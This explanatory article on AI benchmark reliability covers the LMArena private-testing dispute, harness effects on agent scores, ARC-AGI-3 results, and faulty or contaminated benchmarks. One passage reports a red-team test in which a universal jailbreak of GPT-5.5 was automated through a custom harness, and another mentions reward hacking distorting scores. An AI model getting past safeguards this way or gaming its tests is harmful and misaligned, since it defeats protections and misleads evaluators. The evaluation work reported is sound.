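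LMArena disputed this assumption in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, arguing that Singh and colleagues had chosen the spread of their simulated models arbitrarily. In its own simulation, which started from real Arena data and used identical models, the gain was about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. With 3,000 votes between evenly matched models, the standard error is about 6 points, so the highest of 50 scores would be about 14 points too high. LMArena added that the bias shrinks as a released model collects new votes.

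The two sides therefore disagree more about whether selecting a truly better version is a problem than about luck. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note supporting LMArena's reply, argues that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. That is a fair defence if the developer releases the version it selected and rivals have had as many tries. Otherwise, the leaderboard compares one company's best of 27 versions with another's only entry. Singh and colleagues could not see the ratings of Meta's private models, so they could not measure how much Meta gained by choosing among them.

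LMArena also denied favouring large companies. It said that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many versions as the system could handle. It counted nine private tests for Cohere in 2025. LMArena had stressed earlier that it published scores only for models that the developer released. Willison objected that a company could still try dozens of versions, release the best and leave the other scores unpublished.

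A second complaint concerned visitors' prompts, which developers whose models appear on the Arena receive and can use for training. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from none to 70%, its win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 prompts similar to those on the Arena. LMArena replied that a language model judges ArenaHard, so the result may not carry over to human voters. The experiment does show that training on Arena prompts helps on a closely related test, though it brought little benefit on other tasks.

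LMArena accused the paper of undercounting open models, which it said made up 40.9% of the Arena, compared with the paper's figure of about 9%. The figures differ mostly because the paper's 9% covers only fully open-source models. Singh and colleagues counted models with public weights but more restrictive terms separately, at another 30%, which brings their total to 39%.

After the dispute, LMArena promised to mark retired models clearly. If a developer had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, it would also label the released model's score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in. Singh and colleagues had asked for more, including a limit on private versions and permanent publication of every score.

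### Eight models with no significant gap

These cases became well known because the gaps were large, so they are a poor guide to the size of a typical gap. Epoch AI made a more systematic comparison between reported GPQA Diamond scores and scores from its own runs, covering the best model it had tested from each of eight developers.

| Model | Reported score | Epoch AI's score | Difference | Epoch AI's standard error |
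|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Qwen 3 (Alibaba) | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 (DeepSeek) | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Mistral Large 2407 (Mistral) | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 | 2.7 |

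Epoch AI divided each difference by its standard error and set 1.96 as the threshold for significance. No result exceeded 1. Epoch AI concluded that systematic overstatement was rare and found no evidence that developers had raised their scores by voting over many answers.

To count as significant, a reported score had to differ from Epoch AI's by about 4 to 6 points, but pooling the results makes a smaller bias easier to see. Mistral's figure has to be left out because it came from a third party, although the company endorsed it. The other seven reported scores were on average 1.1 points higher than Epoch AI's. If the errors are independent, the standard error of that average is

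√(2.8² + 3.2² + 2.6² + 2.2² + 2.0² + 2.7² + 3.2²) / 7 ≈ 1.0

The 95% confidence interval then runs from about −0.9 to 3.1 points. The average overstatement could be zero or as much as about 3 points, but an average of 5 or 10 points is very unlikely.

The calculation is approximate because Epoch AI's standard errors include variation from the choice of questions, even though both sides used the same ones. They also leave out the random variation in the developers' own runs. If the true error is smaller than 1.0, the average excess of 1.1 points could be real. A real excess would not necessarily mean that anyone inflated a score, since developers know which prompts and answer formats suit their models.

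### When the gaps were large

The largest gaps appeared where outsiders could not use what the developer had tested. On FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-1, o3's headline scores came from a preview with a compute budget that customers never got. Maverick's Arena rating came from a version that Meta did not release, so it was weak evidence about the released model. The GPQA Diamond score that Meta reported at the same launch held up reasonably well, at only 2.8 points above Epoch AI's result.

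The type of test also mattered, because tools and repeated attempts help more on hard mathematics problems than on multiple-choice questions. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's o4-mini solved 33% of the FrontierMath problems at least once in 20 runs, and that GPT-5 solved 46% at least once in 32 runs. A score that counts any success over many attempts can be much higher than one from a single attempt.

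Outside testers can also get a score wrong, and technical failures usually make it too low. When Epoch AI first ran Gemini 2.5 Pro on FrontierMath, 21 of the 290 problems still failed after at least 10 retries because of errors in Google's service, and Epoch AI marked them as incorrect. A later run did not have these errors. In Grok 4's first run on Tier 4, 8 of the 48 problems had similar errors. These failures could account for a few points at most on the main set, far less than the gap for o3.

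The reassuring evidence comes from one simple test and one model per developer. It leaves out Claude 3.5 Sonnet and its 10-point gap on GPQA Diamond. No comparable survey covered reported results on harder tests, where developers had more ways to raise their scores.

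## Mid-2025 to 2026: how the software around AI agents changes the score

By mid-2025, many of the harder benchmarks tested agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps using software tools. A language model only produces text, so to act as an agent it needs a harness, which is software that runs the commands the model writes, returns the results and controls how much of the model's earlier work stays in its input. A test of an agent therefore measures the model and the harness together.

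The problems in SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair test, come from open-source Python projects. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes how a model works through one in Epoch AI's own harness. The model receives the project's code, a description of the problem, a list of tools and a token budget. It calls a tool, for example to open a file or run a command, and then sees the output and a reminder of how many tokens are left. This continues until the model submits its changes or exceeds the budget, in which case it has to submit whatever it has. A program then runs tests on the modified code.

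The model has no memory between these steps, so the harness sends it the history again each time. If every step adds 2,000 tokens, the model reads 110,000 tokens in total over 10 steps and about 10 million over 100 steps. A model can read only a limited amount at once, so on a long task the harness may have to leave out part of the history, and the score can depend on which part.

### Tools, memory, retries and budget

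Some harnesses offer little more than a command line, while others have specialised tools. SWE-agent, for example, shows a file 100 lines at a time and checks each edit for errors. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), a review for Epoch AI, reports that a custom harness raised Claude 3.7's score from 62.3% to 70.2%. DeepSeek's R1 scored 33% with the tools in Epoch AI's runs, while DeepSeek had reported 57.6% with Agentless, the fixed-step harness from the o1 dispute. Some models in Epoch AI's runs often failed problems because they didn't call the tools correctly. Developers tend to optimise their models for particular harnesses, so a model may do badly in an unfamiliar one even if it could have fixed the bug.

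Later models were still sensitive to the harness. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI found that switching harness made a difference of up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. These are probably percentage points, though Epoch AI did not specify. Brand and Denain had earlier put the benefit of a good harness at "up to 20%", which fits the gaps in their three examples much better in percentage points (8, 10 and 25) than in relative terms (13%, 44% and 75%). If the newer figures are relative, a model that scored 70% would move by about 8 points instead of 11, or by 10.5 instead of 15.

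Epoch AI's own scores have changed for this reason too. In February 2026 it upgraded its harness, test environments and token limits, and scores on SWE-bench Verified rose significantly. It retested the most important models and now leaves the older results out of its default chart.

Harnesses also differ in what they let a model remember. Leading models write private reasoning before each action. If the harness discards this reasoning after every step, the model can see what it did but not why. When the history gets too long, a harness may cut off the oldest part (truncation) or replace it with a summary (compaction). OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), a guide for outside testers, reports that GPT-5.5 did better in simulated hacking exercises when the harness used compaction.

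A harness may also repeat a failed command so that one error does not end the task. Some harnesses have the model write several complete solutions, then submit the one that looks best, which costs more and usually scores higher. Brand and Denain recommend looking at the score from a single attempt because it is closer to what people get from a coding tool.

All of these techniques use up the token budget. The UK AI Security Institute ran simulated cyber attacks with budgets of 10 million and 100 million tokens. According to OpenAI's guide, the larger budget improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at 100 million. OpenAI doesn't give the scores behind this percentage, so it can't be compared with the gaps in points above. A score that is still rising when the tokens run out is only a lower limit on what the model can do, and OpenAI recommends that testers label it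 as one.

OpenAI also recommends reporting the expected cost of each success. If each attempt costs *c* and independently succeeds with probability *p*, the average cost per success is *c*/*p*. An attack that costs $50 to try and works 5% of the time therefore costs $1,000 per success on average. Many attackers could afford that, so a 5% success rate is less reassuring than it looks.

### Interfaces and hosting companies

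Outside testers usually reach a model through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. Many use Chat Completions, an older OpenAI format that most other companies also accept, because the same code then works across models. Using this format can lower a model's score. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese AI company MiniMax reported a 23-point difference between its own interface and Chat Completions on τ-bench, the test of using software tools. OpenAI reported gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from using its newer Responses API.

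Both figures come from companies with an interest in having testers use their preferred interface, but such gaps have a plausible technical explanation. If an interface doesn't return a model's private reasoning to it at the next step, the model loses that reasoning, just as it would if the harness discarded it. OpenAI said in July 2026 that it had more than once traced a surprisingly low score to a generic harness that discarded the model's reasoning.

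Hosting companies also make models with public weights harder to test. Epoch AI had to drop some hosts from its GPQA Diamond experiment because they set the maximum reply length too low. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, for example, needs more than 32,000 tokens for a proper run.

The developer's own service would be the natural reference, but Epoch AI notes that it often protects data less well, so testers with secret questions may avoid it. They then look for another host that reproduces a known score. This helps them find faulty hosts, but it weakens the rerun as a check on the developer, because a tester who chooses the host that matches the published score is more likely to confirm that score.

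### Changes of method between releases

A developer's scores for its own successive models may not be comparable either. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all reported results on SWE-bench Verified, with these settings:

| Model | Problems used | Other settings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 489 | tools for running commands, editing files and planning |
| Claude 4 (Anthropic) | 500 | no planning tool, reasoning off |
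| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 500 | apparently as for Claude 4, average of 5 attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 500 | reasoning on, average of 25 attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 500 | maximum reasoning effort, average of 5 attempts |
| o3-mini (OpenAI) | 477 | average of 4 attempts |
| Gemini 3 (Google) | apparently 500 | tools for running commands, editing files and submitting, average of 10 attempts |

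OpenAI kept to its 477 problems until it stopped using the test. Google published few details of its method for Gemini 2.5 but has released a separate methods document with later models.

Averaging 25 attempts instead of 5 makes a score steadier but doesn't tend to raise it. Turning reasoning on or adding a tool can raise the score, so a rise from one Claude model to the next may be partly due to different settings.

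Leaving out problems can change a score by only a limited amount. Suppose a model solves 380 of OpenAI's 477 problems, a score of 79.7%. If it would have failed all 23 missing problems, its score on the full test would be 380/500, or 76.0%. If it would have solved them all, its score would be 403/500, or 80.6%. A rival that scored 78% on all 500 problems could therefore be better or worse.

The real effect is probably much smaller than this range. Testers usually drop problems that do not run reliably on their computers, and these are not necessarily unusually hard for the model. Epoch AI drops 16 problems for this reason, and it calculated that dropping them from another tester's results would have changed GPT-5 mini's score from 59.9% to 59.8%. The 23 problems that OpenAI drops may include different ones, so its scores could shift by more.

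OpenAI made larger changes on AIME, a mathematics competition used as a benchmark. It reported o1's score from a majority vote over 64 answers and o3's from a vote over 8. With GPT-5 it seems to have dropped voting and allowed tools, and it warned readers in a footnote not to compare scores with and without tools directly. Such changes can happen without any intent to mislead. For example, a team that planned ten attempts may have only seven usable ones on launch day, and few companies would delay a release to rerun the other three.

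### ARC-AGI-3: one model, two harnesses

The best-documented dispute over a harness concerns ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026. The test consists of simple turn-based games without instructions, so the player must work out the rules and goal by trial and error. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the score also reflects how many actions a model needs compared with people. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games, and the human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it.

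ARC Prize's *Results* lists an ARC-AGI-3 score of 7.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, dated 9 July 2026, and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 two weeks later. OpenAI investigated its low score in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) and found that ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

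OpenAI reran the public games with retained reasoning and with compaction instead of truncation. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI uses both settings in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI estimated from the game logs that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

The tripling started from 13.3%, not from the 7.8% on ARC Prize's leaderboard, which uses a "semi-private" set of games. ARC Prize keeps these games from the public but has to send them to the developers' servers during a test. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared OpenAI's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, although the two scores came from different sets of games. A score on one set can't easily be converted to a score on the other. ARC Prize considers the public games harder and expects models to score lower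 on them, but GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher.

François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted much of OpenAI's argument in a reply that The Decoder quotes. He accepted general settings that any API customer could use, but not harnesses that were built for the benchmark or contained knowledge of its format. He conceded that letting companies use different settings creates "a potential parity issue", but thought this was tolerable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

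When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize tested it in two harnesses. The standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it saves. The "Provider Adapter" harness uses the developer's own features for managing history, which for Astra were retained reasoning and compaction.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, standard harness | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
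|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

The two scores that people usually quote, 62.7% for about $26,000 and 99.9% for about $19,000, come from different effort settings. At maximum effort, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 98.6% in the adapter. Changing the harness had a larger effect than changing the effort, since Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the adapter than with maximum effort in the standard harness. The adapter was also cheaper at every setting.

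ARC Prize runs each setting only once, which makes small differences hard to interpret. In the standard harness, for example, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning effort as with low effort, and readers can't tell from the table how much of that difference was chance. The 99.9% score was the best of six runs with the adapter, but the other five all exceeded 96%.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, said that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that many people, including TNW in its own launch coverage, compared this score with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. But Sol's score came from the standard harness, with which Astra scored 62.7%, still about eight times as high.

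TNW's title gives the harness too much credit. Astra needed the adapter to get close to 100%, but GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, reached only 38.3% with similar help (retained reasoning and compaction) in OpenAI's own experiment. That experiment used the public games, but the difference between the sets is unlikely to explain a gap of 60 points.

The gap between harnesses persisted in later models. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, scored 70.3% in the standard harness and 100% with an adapter. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% and 97.5%, respectively. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led in the standard harness with 81.2%, while ARC Prize's list of results gives it 97.7%, evidently with an adapter. Whether Anthropic or OpenAI ranks first therefore depends on the harness.

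Other teams have got high scores with their own harnesses. TNW reports that Nvidia built one in which Claude Opus 5 cleared every level. Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, reports 99.95% for the same model in its harness. Opus 5's 30.2% greatly understated what it could do in July if these runs followed Chollet's rule against harnesses made for the benchmark. The high scores are much weaker evidence of that if the harnesses contained knowledge of the games.

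A good harness can also raise a smaller model's score considerably. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026), agents based on an open Qwen model played the games while keeping confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and useful scripts in files. The system scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard of a competition that limited it to one graphics processor for nine hours. That score is not comparable with ARC Prize's verified scores, and Frieder attributes it to a combination of design, training and computing choices, including the files.

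### Equal conditions or the best performance

ARC Prize gives two reasons for using a standard harness. A shared interface allows a like-for-like comparison between companies, and the harness supplies all the information needed to solve each game, so a truly general AI should manage with it. Other testers also chose equal conditions. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, runs every model in one harness that has only a command line, according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. Epoch AI says that customising the harness for each model risks tuning it to the test.

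OpenAI argues that it trains its models to keep their reasoning and supplies them to customers that way, so a test that removes the reasoning measures a product that few people use. Testing every model under the same conditions is also not necessarily neutral, because a harness that discards private reasoning does more harm to a model that relies on it than to one that writes everything important in its notes.

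OpenAI's guide, published two months before the ARC-AGI-3 dispute, had already offered a way to settle such arguments. It asks testers to decide first what claim they want to support and then to choose the harness:

| Claim | Suitable harness | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: the model can do a certain kind of task | the strongest set-up that a capable user would reasonably use | tools, budget, cost and why the set-up is realistic |
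| Comparison: one model does better than another | the same tasks, scoring and budget, with one shared harness or a fixed set of harnesses chosen in advance | the shared conditions and their known limitations |
| Safeguards: the protections withstand a certain kind of attack | the strongest realistic attack, including any harness an attacker would build | the protections tested, the method of attack and its budget |

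OpenAI's example for safeguards is a test of GPT-5.5 by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute's experts found a universal jailbreak, an attack pattern that bypassed the model's protections on every harmful cyber request OpenAI had supplied. They then used Codex to build a harness that applied the pattern automatically throughout long conversations. A tester who only typed harmful requests one at a time could have concluded that the protections were much stronger than they were.

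For comparisons, OpenAI points to METR, which gives all models the same tasks and uses a small set of harnesses. When METR added tasks and moved to new testing software, it announced the change and retested models. The guide also asks testers to check for problems such as reward hacking, which can distort a score in any harness.

Both of Astra's scores are valid under this scheme. The 99.9% supports a claim about capability, and the 62.7% supports a comparison with other models in the standard harness. A customer choosing a product should probably give more weight to the adapter scores, because customers can use the same features. But these scores no longer separate the leading models. GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon were within 3 points of each other with adapters but more than 30 points apart in the standard harness.

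The scheme is sound, but OpenAI has a stake in how testers apply it. The guide suggests Codex as a possible shared harness for comparing coding agents, which could favour the models that OpenAI develops alongside it. In July, OpenAI also advised people comparing models to rely on tests that use its preferred settings. Using a fixed set of harnesses, which the guide also allows, would reduce this advantage but multiply the number of runs.

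### What it costs to run a test again

The cost of a rerun varies widely with the test and the model. Vals AI ran SWE-bench Verified on many models with the same harness and lists what appear to be costs per problem. Claude Opus 4.7 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 both scored 82.0%, with listed costs of $2.42 for Opus and $0.35 for Muse Spark. At those rates, running all 500 problems would cost about $1,200 with Opus and $175 with Muse Spark.

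Repeating the test soon becomes expensive. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $1.22 per problem, or $610 for the whole test. An outsider who averaged 25 attempts, as Anthropic did, would pay about $15,000 for one model on one benchmark, assuming the same cost per problem. To save money, Epoch AI ran each model four times instead of the usual 8 to 32 in its experiment with hosting companies. OpenRouter, a company that connects customers to these hosts, donated the credits for the runs on its own platform.

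The harness affects the cost of a test as well as the score. OpenAI's guide cites the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, where switching to Anthropic's Claude Code harness changed both score and cost on the CORE-Bench benchmark. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra's runs with the standard harness cost 1.5 to 2.5 times as much as its runs with the adapter. Outside testers with little money might therefore be unable to afford the harness that makes models easiest to compare.

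ARC Prize's published policy limits each run to $10,000, but all 12 of the Astra runs cost more than that. Together they came to about $360,000 at customer prices. Five runs in the standard harness at maximum effort would cost about $130,000 and would provide an estimate of chance variation for only one setting of one model. ARC Prize accepts money and API credits from AI companies, including some whose models it tests. Its policy gives these donors no influence over what it tests, how it tests or when it publishes.

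## 2025 to 2026: benchmarks that were solved, leaked or found faulty

If an outsider reruns a benchmark with the developer's harness, budget and settings and gets the same score, the score is reproducible. But both runs used the same questions and scorer, so any fault in them affected both results. In 2025 and 2026, researchers found such faults in several of the most quoted benchmarks.

### Errors that a rerun repeats

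A saturated test hides differences between models. If two models find every problem on a test easy, each may score 98% even if one could solve far harder problems, and rerunning the test would not reveal the difference.

Contamination adds points. Suppose that a model could work out the answers to 60% of the questions and has also memorised the answers to 20% of them, spread evenly over the test. Its expected score is

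0.60 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.68

The memorised answers are stored in the model's weights, so every rerun gives about 68%.

A faulty question or scorer can raise or lower a score. If 15% of the answer keys reject correct answers, a model that can solve 60% of the problems scores 0.85 × 0.60, or 51%, and a perfect model scores 85%. A scorer that accepts incomplete work raises scores.

When a contaminated question also has a wrong official answer, a model that has memorised that answer gets credit, while a model that works out the right answer does not.

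### SWE-bench Verified: 82 flawed problems out of 500

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove faulty problems from an earlier test, SWE-bench. Three software engineers independently checked each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an investigation into whether the models or the test caused the remaining failures. After the investigation, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same.

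Most of the flaws came from the tests used to grade the model's solution. The model never sees these tests, which the developers of each open-source project had written for their own solution.

OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any they flagged. OpenAI found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. For example, the tests for one problem from the Pylint project import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentions. In another 26, the tests checked for features the description left out. One such problem gave the model only one of three bug reports, but the tests covered all three. The other seven had miscellaneous flaws.

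OpenAI found flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems it audited, but it picked those problems for being hard to solve, so the figure can't be used as the error rate of the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of all 500. OpenAI did not audit the other 362. Their tests can't be impossible to pass, since o3 passed them regularly, but some may accept incomplete solutions. The share of all problems with any kind of flaw is therefore probably higher than 16.4%.

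Most of the 82 flawed problems, which OpenAI had described as "extremely difficult or impossible", were evidently not impossible. If no model could pass them, the highest possible score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The best score in February was just below that, which fits the slowdown. But *AI Benchmark Update* (2026), a compilation of scores from other websites, lists 95% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June. A model with that score must have passed at least 57 of the 82.

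A model can pass such a problem by following the project's usual conventions or by remembering what the developers did. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had considered nearly impossible. In one problem from the Django web framework, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned this parameter and roughly which version of Django had introduced it. This shows that knowledge of a project's later history can raise a model's score on a test meant to measure programming, though it doesn't prove that GPT-5.2 had memorised the solution, since an experienced Django programmer might also know about the parameter.

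OpenAI then looked for contamination more systematically. It had GPT-5 question three models (GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) about every problem, changing its approach over 15 turns. Another model judged how much each reply revealed beyond what GPT-5 had supplied, and OpenAI's staff checked the published examples. All three models reproduced original solutions or details of problem descriptions. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, which it could hardly have worked out from the bug report. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a problem's description and solution when given only its ID number.

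These examples are strong evidence that all three models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI didn't publish the share of problems affected or estimate how many points the models gained. Its conclusion that higher scores increasingly reflect exposure to the benchmark is plausible, but measuring the effect would require a comparison with newly written problems, like Scale AI's 2024 comparison for school arithmetic.

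### SWE-Bench Pro: recommended, then withdrawn

OpenAI's announcement recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. The same search had found fewer and milder signs of contamination in it, and no model could reproduce a complete solution from memory. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best score on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited the benchmark, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation.

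The audit began with an automated filter that examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts for all 731 tasks. It flagged 286 of them for two separate reviews:

- AI agents built on Codex worked inside each project's code, where they could run the tests and investigate why models had failed. After several such investigations of each task, a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
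- Five experienced engineers reviewed each task. They formed their own opinions from the description, the tests and the reference solution before they consulted the automated analysis. This review found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

These percentages are shares of the whole benchmark, unlike the 59.4% for SWE-bench Verified. However, neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the audit missed any faults there. The engineers also saw only tasks that the filter had flagged, which may have made them more likely to find fault. Mixing in some unflagged tasks without telling the engineers would have helped to check for both problems.

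Strict tests, missing requirements and misleading instructions can make correct work fail, but tests that check too little can raise scores by letting incomplete work pass. The engineers chose such lax tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%. Excluding those tasks leaves about 180 faulty tasks by the engineers' count, or 170 by the agents', that could block a correct solution. If no model could pass any of them, the highest possible score would be 75% to 77%. The record is 80.3%, so a model passed at least 26 of them, and here too some tasks labelled "broken" were still possible to pass.

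Faulty tasks can explain at most 34 points of the 57-point rise, and only if models went from solving none of the 249 tasks that the engineers judged broken to solving all of them. At least 23 points must have come from the other tasks, although contamination could have contributed to those points.

OpenAI attributes the faults in both benchmarks to their use of tests from open-source projects. Developers write these tests to check one particular change, often after a long discussion that the model never sees, and not to define what every correct solution must do. OpenAI now wants experienced programmers to write new tasks specifically for testing models.

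### FrontierMath: errors in 147 problems out of 350

The FrontierMath problems were original and mostly unpublished, which protected them from leaks but not from mistakes. In January 2026, Epoch AI found faults in two problems in Tier 4, the hardest set. The fault in one was in the grader, so Epoch AI could mark the models' saved answers again without a rerun. In May, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all problems. The corrected version followed on 12 June, with the changes listed in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026):

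| Part of the test | Problems before | Corrected | Removed | Problems after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 |

The 147 corrected or removed problems are 42% of the original 350. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical" and reports that every model's score rose but the rankings stayed similar. Claude Fable 5 had the top scores on the new version, with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4.

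*FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by the consulting firm Digital Applied, reports that GPT-5.5's Tier 4 score rose from about 35% on the original FrontierMath to 72.5% on the second version. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* gives the new score as about 75%. The rise suggests that many of the errors in the original version had caused Epoch AI's grader to reject correct answers.

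The corrections could account for most of this rise, but probably not all. Epoch AI scores models only on the private problems. Tier 4 had 48 of these before the correction and 41 after. A score of 35% on the old set is 17 correct answers. Even if GPT-5.5 had failed all seven removed problems and now solved all 12 corrected ones, it would score 29 out of 41, or 71%. Chance may explain the rest, since the standard error on 41 problems is about 7 points.

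The errors also lowered the highest possible score. If every faulty problem in Tiers 1–3 rejected the right answer, a perfect model would have scored only 57% there, so GPT-5.4 Pro's score of about 50% on the old version may have been closer to the maximum than it appeared. When GPT-5 was new, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* put an upper limit on what models of that time could solve. Wrong answer keys, rather than difficult mathematics, may explain part of that limit.

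Errors in benchmark problems can also distort checks for contamination. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 10 of the 20 problems that OpenAI could not see but only 5 of the 28 that OpenAI could see. Contamination would have produced the opposite result, and chance would seldom produce a gap this large. The hidden problems were probably easier for the model or had fewer errors. Comparing hidden and visible problems reliably tests for contamination only if the two groups are otherwise similar.

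### How common faulty questions are

Stanford HAI's AI Index reports a much wider range of error rates. It cites a review of nine benchmarks in which the share of invalid questions ranged from 2% on MMLU Math to 42% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. The figures come from *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025), but that paper does not present them as error rates.

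Truong and colleagues developed a way to find bad benchmark questions without reading every question. They collected the results of 40 to 91 models on each benchmark. If a test measures a single ability, models that do well overall should tend to do better on each question. A question that weak models get right and strong models get wrong breaks this pattern. The team scored every question by how well its results correlated with those of the other questions, then had experts examine the 50 most suspicious ones on each benchmark.

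"Precision@50" is the share of those 50 that the experts confirmed as invalid. It measures how well the method finds bad questions. It is not the share of bad questions in the whole benchmark, for the same reason that 59.4% was not the error rate of SWE-bench Verified.

The AI Index chart labels its axis "Precision@50", but it appears to print the number of invalid questions as if it were a percentage. The highest precision in the paper is 84%, or 42 of 50 questions, while the highest bar in the chart is 42%. Other bars show 9%, 23% and 31%, which can't be percentages of 50 questions because each question counts for 2%.

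For GSM8K, 42 confirmed faults among 997 questions would mean an error rate of at least 4%, but the paper also contains better estimates. It cites one of about 5% and uses labels from an earlier manual review that marked 88 of the 997 questions (9%) as invalid. An expert guided by the new method found 16 more, bringing the total to about 10%.

The share of questions counted as faulty depends heavily on whether scoring errors are included. The team also checked the first 100 GSM8K questions and judged about 30 invalid, but only about two were ambiguous or had a wrong answer key. For the other 28 or so, the scoring program had rejected correct answers because of their format, in one case accepting "$7" but not "$7.00".

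A language model used as a scorer can make subtler mistakes. Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, examined Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 competition problems. They edited the text of 647 problems and set aside 247 that a model could not solve as written or an automatic judge could not mark. Some referred to a missing picture. When GPT-5 correctly pointed out that it needed the picture, the benchmark's original judge, Omni-Judge, marked the reply as wrong.

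Ballon and colleagues then had Omni-Judge and GPT-5 mini mark five models' answers to the remaining problems. Gemini 3 Pro ranked first only when GPT-5 mini did the marking. On the hardest problems, Omni-Judge scored Gemini 3 Pro 12 points lower than GPT-5 mini did. Two mathematicians reviewed 100 of the 338 GPT-5 answers on which the judges disagreed. Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the reviewed cases where the problem and reference answer were both sound.

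The 96.4% figure covers only the answers on which the judges disagreed. They agreed on about 92% of GPT-5's answers, so Omni-Judge's overall error rate on them was probably closer to 7%, plus any mistakes that both judges made. An error rate of 7% is enough to reorder models whose scores are a few points apart.

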